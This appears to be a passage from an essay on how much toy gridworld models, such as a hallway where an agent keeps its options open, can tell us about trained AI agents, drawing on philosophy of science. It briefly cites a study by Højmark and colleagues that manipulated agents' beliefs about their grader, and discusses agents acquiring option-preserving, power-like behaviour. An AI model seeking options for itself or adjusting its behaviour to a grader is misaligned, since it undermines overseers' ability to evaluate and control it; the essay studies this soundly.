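Whether failure on a grid matters depends on why the method failed. The penalties that could keep the agent at the start of the hallway will cause the same difficulty on a map of any size if doing the job uses something up. A method that relies on talking to people about what they want can't be used in the hallway, where there is nobody to talk to, so its failure there would be no evidence against it. Success on a grid is weaker evidence than either side of the dispute needs, because a method can succeed there without encountering the hard cases.

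Philosophers of science have asked similar questions about toy models in other fields. Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann distinguish models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from models that stand alone. A model of the solar system with a single planet is extremely simplified, but Newtonian mechanics specifies what it leaves out, so it can help to explain how real planets move. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has no such theory behind it. It places two kinds of counters on a board and moves any counter that has too few neighbours of its own kind. The counters separate into large blocks even when each needs only a modest share of similar neighbours. This shows how segregation could arise without strong prejudice, but not that it arose that way in any real city.

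As a model of trained agents, the hallway seems closer to Schelling's board. It belongs to the theory of Markov decision processes, but that theory describes optimal behaviour, and nobody has confirmed that trained networks behave optimally in general. The hallway can show how an agent could come to keep its options open without valuing them for their own sake. To show that this explains a particular agent's behaviour, researchers have to change its goal or beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader.

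Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, has warned that a simple model can resemble one of Galileo's experiments, which isolate a single cause, while its result depends on details the modeller added to make the problem solvable. One way to check is to vary those details. The majority for east disappears when we redraw room A as ten cells, so it depends on how the map was drawn. The rule that option value is never negative is more robust, because it holds for any rewards and any odds, as long as the agent acts sensibly on what it learns.
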